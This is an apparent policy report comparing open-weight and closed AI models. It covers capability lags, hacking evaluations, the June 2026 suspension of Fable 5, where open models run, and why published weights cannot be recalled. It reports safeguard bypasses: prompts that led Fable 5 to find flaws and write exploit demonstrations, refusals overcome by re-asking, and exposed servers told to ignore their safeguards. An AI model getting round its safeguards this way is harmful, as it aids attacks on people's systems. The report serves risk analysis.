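The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis designed for comparing models released years apart. A simple average of test scores can't do that, because models outgrow the tests and the firm replaces them, so scores from 2024 and 2026 may rest on different questions. The Progress Index uses item response theory, a method that examiners also use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*. In the simplest version of the theory, the model's chance of answering correctly is:

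1 / (1 + *e*^(*d* − *a*))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is a unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. Two models that never took the same test can still be placed on the same scale if other models took both tests. The index uses each model's highest-scoring setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends*.

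To find an open model's lag, Raschka looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June. The leader on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The lag depends on the day it is calculated. It was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November. It has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone publishes a better open model. When they were released, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, Kimi K3 95, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Ergo 175.

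Closed models also improve in jumps, so the lag is a poor guide to the difference in quality. The 14-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo corresponds to 84 days, while the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the leader corresponds to 93. If an open model scores just below one closed release, it has to be compared with an earlier one, which can lengthen its lag by months.

### Tests of hacking

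The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking ability separately. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that open models lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI considers 18 of them suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 for an expert. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February, at every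 level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The upper figure comes from longer attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step break-in on which Kimi K3 was later tested. AISI gave each model ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 also kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 until step 11, then got stuck. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model that gets stuck lacks the hacking skill for the next step or has lost track of a long plan.

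In a long attack, small differences between models can greatly change how often they finish. On 23 July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added results for Kimi K3. (CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is AISI's American counterpart.) Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. The best two models finished the attack in six and seven of their ten attempts, while Kimi K3 finished it once. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attack, a 10% chance of finishing would require a 93% chance of success at each step, while a 70% chance would require 99%. Real steps are not equally hard, as GLM-5.2's trouble after step 11 suggests, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement at each step could allow a model that finishes occasionally to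 finish reliably.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For $1,000, an attacker could make 11 attempts with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with DeepSeek. Low prices let a criminal try hundreds of companies and concentrate on those with the worst defences, although repetition won't help a model that always gets stuck in the same place. The open models' safeguards were barely an obstacle. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got round this by asking again.

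Irregular, an outside tester, reached a similar result for Kimi K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model clearly improved on GLM-5.2, which had often finished the early stages of an attack but had solved no challenges in one set. On a harder set, Kimi K3 made progress but produced no verified solution.

### Five lags for one model

Several groups tested GLM-5.2 soon after its release, so it is useful for comparing their methods. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average over current tests, to find the first closed model that reached the same level, much as Raschka does. CAISI ran its own general and hacking tests.

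| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The longest lag estimated for the same model is twice the shortest, partly because the tests use different questions. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores. A published lag may therefore understate how far behind open models are for a customer whose work doesn't resemble a public test.

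The estimated lag also depends on the rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. It recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is generous because an open model can pass while the best estimate of its score is still lower. When Epoch AI required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag in the same data was six months.

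All these lags compare open models with closed models that the public can use, and companies may have better models in private. This comparison is the right one for predicting what customers would do in a suspension, because they never had the private models. It is of little use for assessing accidents inside a laboratory, where the relevant models are the private ones.

Researchers also disagree about the trend. The average lag measured by Epoch AI rose from three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four in early 2026, while the lag AISI measured on hacking shrank. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that no fixed set of tests can settle the question. People design a test to separate the models of their own time, but developers then improve their scores until nearly every good model does well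 and the test no longer distinguishes between them.

Cloutier and colleagues divide recent AI development into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In each era, a closed developer pulls ahead with a discovery, and the others work out what it did and catch up. For the first era, the researchers compared Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on the school-style word problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs that were hard in 2023. They found that the time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved from each era to the next.

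Three eras give only two halvings, which is weak evidence for a law. An open model can also match the first closed model of an era and still be well behind the newest. But the idea of a cycle helps reconcile the figures on hacking. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from 16 October that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. If the gap moves in cycles, a suspension gains the most time just after a closed developer has jumped ahead, and much less a few months later.

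### Everyday work and dangerous work

Most customers only need a model that can do their job, and by the summer of 2026 open models could do a good deal of paid work. Cloutier and colleagues wrote that nobody had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work in early 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could handle many of the programming and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

Developers quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* had mixed experiences with GLM-5.2. Some had built a chat bot and a software agent with it over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong, while others complained that it went in circles and doubted itself. The model also used about 42,000 tokens on a task that took GPT-5.5 only 16,000, so customers who switched from GPT-5.5 for the lower price per token would save less than expected. Claude Opus 4.8 used 41,000 tokens on the same task, so customers who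 switched from it would not have this problem.

The same lag leaves open models further behind on tasks where AI is improving quickly. Epoch AI tested whether models could follow the assembly of IKEA furniture in photographs. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models were about seven months behind. At that average pace, a seven-month lag is a gap of about 36 percentage points. A business that needed the newest ability of this kind would find an open substitute almost useless, even if the substitute could write emails well.

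How well open models can replace closed ones varies just as much for dangerous work. To break into a computer through a flaw in its software, an attacker has to find the flaw and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws in evaluations by the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep. Neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 ever took full control in the harder task of writing exploits for Chrome's engine. So in June, an open model could replace a closed one for finding flaws, but not for the most serious attacks on a browser.

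In a report dated 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working one-click exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than discovering a flaw, because the fix shows where the flaw is. Firefox's developers publish fixes in its source code before the updated browser reaches users, so an exploit is useful until users receive the update.

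Suspending closed models would not prevent attacks built from published fixes, because open models can already carry them out. Browser developers would do more good by shortening the delay before updates reach users.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the lag for biology, and AISI warns that its results on hacking do not carry over to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with, but that measures willingness to answer, not the quality of the answers. Using the measured lag on hacking to set a pledge's danger level for biological weapons would therefore be guesswork.

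### What stopped in June 2026

The only large withdrawal of leading models so far came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work.

Anthropic received the order to cut off foreign nationals at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It switched off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

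According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, after almost 19 days, and access through the cloud companies was to follow as quickly as possible. *Quantitative Analysis* dates the end of the order to 1 July and the return to 3 July, but Anthropic's own record is the better source. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change.

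When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique that had prompted the order in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests than before. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8. Subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, and had to buy credits after that. Any fall in its use in July could therefore reflect the new terms as much as customers lost during the suspension.

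The reason for the order suggests a problem with limiting a pledge to closed models, because open models may have the same capabilities. Amazon researchers had found prompts that got round Fable 5's safeguards, so that it identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic tried the same work on other models, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Kimi K2.7 comes from a family of models whose weights Moonshot publishes. Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its evidence. If Anthropic was right, the order did not keep these capabilities from anyone who had an open Kimi model.

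Open models have already caught up with Fable 5 on the Progress Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out 145 days after the order, scores higher. Had Fable 5 stayed offline, an open model would still have matched its general ability within 145 days, assuming Moonshot had progressed at the same speed. Fable 5's return may have helped Moonshot, if the company trained on its answers. The 145-day figure covers only general ability, and open models may take longer to match Mythos 5's hacking ability.

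### Where the users went

No public data track individual Fable 5 users from one model to another. The best substitute is the OpenRouter record in *Quantitative Analysis*, although the launch of GLM-5.2 makes that record harder to interpret.

Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when it was suspended, so the episode is a weak test of whether users would switch to open-weight models. The research firm Forrester pointed out at the time that few companies had had time to build anything on it. Most users could also return to the Claude model they had used the week before. OpenRouter's totals fit this explanation. Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens there in the week before Fable 5 appeared and 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the suspension, though the second figure was lower than in the week of the launch.

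Closed rivals may have picked up some of the users who did leave. Between the week of the order and the last full week of the suspension, OpenAI's share of OpenRouter traffic rose from 2.9% to 4.5%, a gain of about 0.6 trillion tokens a week, while Anthropic lost about 0.3 trillion.

Kilo, which sells programming tools, reported a move to open models. *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* says that MiniMax M3, an open-weight model, became the third most popular model among Kilo's users on OpenRouter after the withdrawal. But MiniMax's share of all OpenRouter traffic fell from 15.6% to 11.3% over the same weeks. Kilo's users may have moved to M3 while others left MiniMax, or M3 may already have been popular with them. Kilo gives no figure for the weeks before the withdrawal.

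Price has probably moved more users than the June order did. Tunguz found that open models made up 22–25% of OpenRouter use in 2025. A later post on the same blog, *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (2026), updated on 31 August 2026, put them at 69.1% of the tokens that OpenRouter attributes to named models. With a split like that, danger in the earlier displacement example would fall by 33% instead of 60%.

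That share would be misleading for the whole market, because OpenRouter is small and most ChatGPT and Claude customers never use it. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, one host of open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August. OpenRouter's entire traffic in late June was about 32 trillion tokens a week. Any count of where users went misses most of the movement if it leaves out the hosts and the closed companies' own applications.

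Users can switch models quickly. Reuters, citing figures from the research organisation RAND, reported that Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3% to 13% within two months of DeepSeek-R1's release, even though every American model was still on sale. Nobody has ever suspended all the leading closed models at once, so any estimate of how many people would switch to open-weight ones is a guess.

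### Attackers who already use open models

Some attackers have no need to switch because they already use open models. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were using cheap open models, although the closed models on sale at the time were better at hacking. These attackers must have had reasons other than capability, and the obvious ones are price and the lack of monitoring.

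Suspending closed models would hardly affect these attackers. But the finding does not show what proportion of attackers use open models, and those who go after better-protected targets may still depend on closed ones.

AISI regards open models' lag behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders who have the best closed models, but a suspension that switches off those models uses up that time. In June, the American organisations that got Mythos 5 back first had been without it for two weeks, and partners abroad waited longer. During that time, a criminal with a downloaded copy of an open model could have kept using it.

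## Where open-weight models run and who could switch them off

Running copies of open-weight models fall into four groups, according to who controls the machine. A company that had signed the pledge could stop a criminal's copy on its servers within a day, but if the copy ran on the criminal's own computer, probably nobody else would know it was there.

| Where the copy runs | Who can stop it | Who can see that it runs |
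|---|---|---|
| Commercial host | The host | The host and its customers |
| Company or government server | The organisation, or the cloud company that rents it the server | The organisation; a cloud company sees a busy machine but may not know which model is on it |
| Personal machine | The owner | Usually only the owner |
| Server outside any signatory's jurisdiction | The operator and the local authorities | The same people, and outsiders if the server answers requests from the internet |

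A host in a country where nobody has signed a pledge belongs in the last row, because its location matters more than its type of business.

### How much memory a model needs

Memory largely determines which of these machines can run a model. At half a byte per weight, the 2.8 trillion weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 need 1.4 terabytes, the combined memory of about 44 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. A model with 30 billion weights needs 15 gigabytes and fits on one card.

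K3's actual files are somewhat larger, at about 1.56 terabytes, and would take 49 cards to hold. *I researched the practical GPU specs for Kimi-K3*, a post on Hugging Face, explains that the files mix four-bit weights (half a byte each) with sixteen-bit ones.

Compression rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values, sixteen of them at four bits and only four at two bits. Rounding causes small errors, which add up as the calculation passes through the layers. Moonshot rounded K3's weights to four bits during the later stages of training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, so the training could correct for the errors. Others have since compressed the published weights further. Featherless, a host that sells access to K3, lists what each version loses:

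| Average bits per weight | File size | 32-gigabyte cards needed | What the model loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1,560 GB | 49 | Nothing |
| 2.5 | 861 GB | 27 | Some accuracy in long chains of reasoning |
| 1.7 | 594 GB | 19 | So much that K3's published test scores no longer apply |
| 1.3 | 466 GB | 15 | More than any other version |

Most home computers have room for one or two such cards, so compression alone will not bring K3 into the home.

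K3 uses only 104 billion of its weights for each token, selecting 16 of 896 blocks of weights known as experts. This reduces calculation but not memory use, because the next token may need any of the other blocks. Someone without enough graphics chips can keep the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper and slower. The computer must then read about 52 gigabytes for every token. At 576 gigabytes a second, it could in theory produce 11 tokens a second, though the real speed would be well below that. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, another Hugging Face post, proposes doing this on older business servers. Featherless considers the method good enough for jobs that can run overnight but too slow for agents.

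A model also needs working memory. For every token it has read, the computer stores intermediate results from each layer so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Suppose a 30-billion-weight model has 64 layers and stores 2,048 numbers per layer, at two bytes each. Each token then takes up:

64 × 2,048 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

After loading the weights, a 32-gigabyte card has 17 gigabytes left, enough for about 65,000 tokens, which is plenty for a conversation. Agents need more because they reread their instructions, files and earlier results at every step. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts the average agent request in October at 86,200 tokens, which would take about 23 gigabytes with this model. The card's owner would have to shorten what the agent reads, compress the working memory, or choose one of the newer models that store less per token.

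### Commercial hosts

Few customers can afford to run K3 at full quality themselves. Featherless estimates that it takes two servers with eight Nvidia H200 chips each, which cost about $740,000 to buy or $50,000 a month to rent. Featherless gains when customers don't buy their own servers, but the size of K3's files alone requires a large machine.

A host knows which models it is running, but it may know much less about what customers do with them. The host Featherless, for example, advertises that it does not log prompts or answers. A pledge that relied on hosts to monitor for abuse would have to require them to do so.

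Fireworks AI reported in July 2026 that it was handling more than 40 trillion tokens a day (*Announcing our Series D and $1B ARR*). Cloutier and colleagues note that this was twice what OpenAI's service for developers had handled at the end of March. In November, Fireworks said that customised models alone accounted for more than 40 trillion tokens a day. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, expected the company's total to be well above 100 trillion.

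Fireworks' two statements are hard to reconcile. In July the company said that over 95% of its tokens came from models specialised on customers' data, which would be about 38 trillion a day. In November it said that traffic from its customised models had more than doubled since the summer, which would put it at 76 trillion a day or more. Perhaps the company defined "customised" more narrowly in November. Lambert calls all available measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

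Open models' share of all AI use is just as uncertain. In January 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said one token in four came from an open model (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, 2026). That was close to the 31% OpenRouter had recorded in early December 2025, but OpenRouter's figure had risen to 78% by the last full week of November 2026. Vercel, which runs a similar service for developers, reported 56% for August (Kitson, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, 2026). Huang's estimate is probably out of date for developers, but it may still be about right for AI use overall, because neither service counts people using the ChatGPT or Claude apps.

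Although token counts give a different picture, closed models still received nearly three-quarters of what OpenRouter's customers spent. Agents sent 79% of the tokens in November, and nearly all of an agent's tokens are text it reads, often for the tenth or hundredth time. Token counts therefore give a lot of weight to cheap, repetitive reading.

### Servers that organisations run themselves

When a bank or ministry runs an open model on its own hardware, only that organisation can switch it off. A Hugging Face site for Dell's customers lists one such model, K3, as compatible with a Dell server that organisations can buy. If the organisation rents a server instead, the cloud company can also shut that server down.

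Download figures are a poor measure of how many such copies exist. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and counted 2.04 billion downloads from Hugging Face by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. About 75% were of models with fewer than 10 billion weights. This is weak evidence that most open-model use takes place on small machines, because automated downloads inflate the count most for small models, and a company can download a large model once and copy it to a thousand servers.

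Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash shows that downloads can be a poor measure of a model's use. The model has 309 billion weights, far too many to run on a gaming graphics card. Within about a month of its release in December 2025, it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open models. Its downloads were not correspondingly high because a few hosts had loaded the model and served it to everyone else.

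The largest models have still spread widely. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million downloads by 23 May. Even if only one in 10,000 downloads left a lasting copy, more than 1,000 copies would exist, and anyone holding one could share it after the hubs removed the model.

Many organisations would rather have a host run open models for them. In a survey of 1,411 developers for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% named computing costs as a challenge of using open models, 24% named maintenance and 23% named the difficulty of deployment. These obstacles make a pledge to suspend AI systems easier to carry out, because they keep customers on machines that a host can switch off.

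### Personal machines

Nobody can count the models running on home computers unless the owners have opened those computers to the internet, deliberately or by mistake. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, accepts requests only from the same machine by default, but changing one setting lets anyone on the internet send it requests.

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that two security organisations, SentinelLABS and Censys, searched for such machines for 293 days and found 175,108 of them in 130 countries. Over a third appeared only once. About 23,000 appeared more than 100 times and accounted for 76% of all sightings. China had the largest share of any country, at a little over 30%, according to The Hacker News (2026).

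SentinelLABS attributed 32% of these machines to the largest cloud companies and another 32% to telecom and residential networks, though a different classification method put 56% on the kind of networks that supply home internet. The cloud companies could disable the machines in their share, about 56,000. SentinelLABS notes that no company can do this for a machine in someone's home. Between 16% and 19% of the machines could not be classified, so an investigator might be able to watch one answer questions without learning whom to ask to turn it off.

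The models were mostly small, most commonly with 8 to 14 billion weights, and 72% of the compressed formats in use were four-bit. SentinelLABS concluded that central action could not turn these machines off. But it also found that most ran models from the same few families, led by Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, so the decisions of a few developers had determined what thousands of people were running.

The scan missed every machine using Ollama's default setting and every machine running models with other programs. If it missed 100 machines for each one it found, it missed about 17.5 million. The figure of 100 is a guess, and the scan doesn't rule out one ten times larger or smaller.

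### Servers outside any signatory's jurisdiction

MacCarthy sees offshore hosts as the main obstacle to a ban, and they would be a problem for a voluntary pledge too. A host that has not signed can keep serving a suspended model over the internet, including to customers in the signatories' own countries. The signatories would often know about it, because a host has to advertise to find customers, but knowing would not give them the power to stop it.

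Marketplaces and governments could make an open-weight model harder to reach. A marketplace such as OpenRouter could drop hosts that refused to suspend a listed model, and governments could go further by blocking payments. Determined customers would find a way round both measures, but many businesses would not try.

How much use falls into this group depends mostly on China. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba signed a pledge covering the services they run themselves, much of it would move into the first row of the table. Private servers whose operators wanted to stay hidden would remain out of reach, and nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

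### How soon frontier performance reaches a gaming card

Abilities that now require a host's servers later become available on home computers. Epoch AI estimated that one top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In its data, a Qwen3 model with about 30 billion weights, released on 29 July 2025, scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's index. OpenAI's o3-mini, released six months earlier on 30 January, was the first closed model to score at least that high, with 55. Epoch AI warned that developers tune small models for particular tests more often than large ones, so the lag in practical work may be longer.

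Those data end in August 2025. An open model that fits on one card can't be better than the best open model, so the lag for gaming cards in early 2026 was probably at least the four months that Epoch AI found for open models of any size.

Mozilla's September 2026 figures suggest that models able to run on a single graphics chip or server are still much weaker than the leading model. On Artificial Analysis's index, the best single-chip model scored 23 points below the leader, and the best single-server model scored 10 points below. In Epoch AI's older data, the Qwen3 model was 16 points below GPT-5. The gap may not have widened from 16 points to 23, because Artificial Analysis changed its tests between the two measurements. Mozilla's single chip may also have more memory than a gaming card, in which case home users are more than 23 points behind.

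If the lag is still 6 to 12 months, a model running on a gaming card will match the general ability of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, between December 2026 and June 2027. After that, a suspension by hosts could no longer keep that level of ability from anyone with a good gaming computer. Dangerous abilities could take longer, since hacking ability has lagged behind general performance in larger open models.

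### How much use a few dozen hosts could stop

OpenRouter's customers could choose from 131 hosts in 2026, up from 78 a year earlier. A pledge would not need every host to sign, because a few handle much of the traffic. Lambert follows the market mainly through three companies, Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI. He thinks Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds probably have a large share too, but he has not seen them publish separate figures for open models.

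The effect of a suspension by a few dozen large hosts depends on three fractions, multiplied together:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight use that runs on commercial hosts | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Hosted use that the participating hosts handle | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Use that ends instead of moving elsewhere | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| **Open-weight use stopped** | **18%** | **39%** | **73%** |

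All nine inputs are judgements, although the figures above constrain some of them. If every machine in the Ollama scan processed a million tokens a day, the total would be about 0.18 trillion, less than half a percent of what Fireworks reported in July. Even with 100 hidden machines for each visible one, home use would come to less than 18 trillion tokens. A hosted share below half therefore seems unlikely, unless companies and governments run far more on their own servers than anyone has disclosed. The low case puts the hosted share at 60% because they might.

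Participation by hosting companies makes the most difference. In the low case, half of hosted use is with companies that don't take part, many of them in China. If participating companies handled 90% of hosted use and nothing else changed, the share of use stopped would rise from 18% to 32%. It would probably rise further, because customers would have fewer non-participating companies to switch to.

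The hosts' share of use also depends on the model's size. Hosts probably handle close to 90% of K3's use, or even more, because so few people can run it themselves. For a 30-billion-weight model, their share could be below 60%. A suspension by hosts would therefore work best on the largest models, which are also the most capable.

The table also assumes that hosts stop customised versions of the listed models. If Fireworks had suspended only the original models in July, less than 5% of its traffic would have stopped. Fireworks could identify versions that customers made with its tools, but might not recognise one that a customer trained elsewhere and uploaded.

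### Why the most dangerous use may continue

An attacker's use is too small to noticeably affect these totals. The 100 million tokens that AISI allowed for each attack on a simulated network are one part in 400,000 of what Fireworks processed on a single day in July. Whether a suspension ended a fifth of open-weight use or nearly three-quarters, it could stop several serious attacks or none.

Attackers also have reasons to avoid commercial hosts, because accounts leave payment records and hosts may be watching for abuse. Suppose, hypothetically, that 80% of ordinary use runs on participating hosts, but only 30% of attackers' use does. If a tenth of that ordinary use and half of that attacker use moves elsewhere, the suspension ends 72% of ordinary use and 15% of attackers' use. Attackers wouldn't need unusual skill for such a difference to arise, only more caution about being seen and less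 willingness to stop than ordinary users.

An attacker can rent the hardware to run a large model privately instead of spending $740,000. At the median price Featherless gives, 16 H200 chips rent for about $69 an hour, or $1,650 a day. *Kimi K3*, an article from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, recommends that developers rent if they want to try the model without buying hardware. A gang hoping for a large ransom could afford to rent the chips for a week. The rental company could end the contract if it knew what the customer was doing, but it may not be able to tell the job from any other.

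Some attackers may not have to pay for computing. Anyone who finds an unprotected machine running Ollama can send it work, while the owner pays for the electricity. SentinelLABS identified about 5,000 capable machines that were online 87% of the time on average. Almost half of all the machines in its scan were set up to let the model use tools, for example to run programs or retrieve data. At least 201 had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards. Small models on these machines are good enough for spam and fraudulent emails, and messages sent through a home connection appear to come from an ordinary household. Switching off the commercial hosts would not affect these machines.

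Hosts have much more influence over dangers that require a lot of computing. A gaming card running a 30-billion-weight model has enough working memory for only about one agent on a long task, so running 10,000 such agents would take thousands of cards or a data centre. Most of that capacity belongs to companies that could sign a pledge. Someone who wants instructions for making a pathogen needs little computing. If an open model could give useful instructions, a server producing only one token a second could write 10,000 tokens of them in less than three hours.

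## Whether released weights can be withdrawn or made to expire

Stopping websites from hosting a model's weights would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Between 2023 and 2025, four well-known models disappeared from websites that had offered them, but all four remained available elsewhere.

### Four withdrawals

On 24 February 2023, Meta offered LLaMA, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the whole package on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The link used BitTorrent, which lets people who have a file send pieces of it to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. CyberScoop found the model easy to download through several such links. Someone had also asked Meta to add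 such a link to its page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. In a copyright notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories derived from it, but the BitTorrent copies did not depend on GitHub. A 6 June letter to Mark Zuckerberg, published by Senator Hawley's office (2023), still asked what Meta would do about the model's "unrestrained availability".

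Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM-2, which its researchers released on 15 April 2024 and deleted within hours. In a statement reproduced by Android Authority, the developers apologised for having "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people downloaded the model before it was deleted, then uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The commercial host OctoAI had also loaded the model and kept offering it after the withdrawal, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI chose that name because it planned to swap in newer models, but anyone searching hosts for "WizardLM" would have missed it.

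Runway's image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 disappeared from Hugging Face around the end of August 2024. Researchers at Stanford had found hundreds of images of child sexual abuse in a dataset used to train it. IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that the model was downloaded more than six million times in the month before its removal. Hugging Face said it had not taken the model down and referred the writers to Runway, which did not reply. Civitai, another model-hosting site, kept the model and hundreds of its derivatives.

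By 7 September there was an unofficial copy on Hugging Face itself, and the removal mostly caused inconvenience. When forum user aki0327 reported that the old address returned an error, another user posted the copy's address. The download counter on Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page once showed 3.77 million and Hugging Face later showed 2.36 million, so the counter evidently covers only recent downloads.

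On 31 October 2025, Google removed Gemma 3 from AI Studio, a website for trying its models, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Gemma had invented criminal allegations against her. Google said it wanted to prevent confusion, because people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions. It did not withdraw the weights, and VentureBeat reports that developers could still connect their programs to the model. Three weeks later, in a letter quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator objected that developers had already built the same weights into hundreds of applications. She told Google to shut its models down until it could control them. Google could shut down Gemini, but not the copies of Gemma on other people's machines.

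### What taking down a page achieves

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls removing a model from a hub a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but notes that motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied image models advertised for harmful uses and found that about 12% had been banned from their original hubs but were still accessible. Because that is a share of all the models in the study, including those that were never banned, it does not show how often bans fail.

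Withdrawing weights quickly only partly limits their spread. Kimi K3's files take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, so withdrawing such a model within a day would interrupt many home users. But a host with a connection a hundred times faster would have finished downloading it in about 21 minutes, and could then pass the files on.

Developers of closed models can withdraw a release. In April 2025, OpenAI restored the previous version of GPT-4o after outsiders found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over three million downloads a month, whose release the company could not have reversed.

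### Why a weights file has no off switch

A plain weights file holds only data, and a separate program does the calculation. The developer can put an expiry date in its own program, but users can run the same weights with a different one. The file does not change with age, so it will give the same results in ten years.

Building the switch into the weights, by training the model to refuse all requests after a certain date, would not help much because a model has no clock. It learns the date from the text it receives, which the user controls. Training it to stop when it reads a secret phrase would not help much either, because someone would have to deliver the phrase to every copy, and anyone who learned it could disable, for example, a hospital's model. A user could also retrain the model to ignore the date or the phrase.

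Separate filters have the same weakness. In the summer of 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open model that screens text and images against written rules, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Shieldstral can protect an honest business from misuse by its customers, but someone running a model for a harmful purpose can leave the filter out.

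This leaves two technical approaches. A developer can remove a dangerous ability before publishing the weights, or publish them in a form that stops working without somebody's permission.

### Filtering the training data

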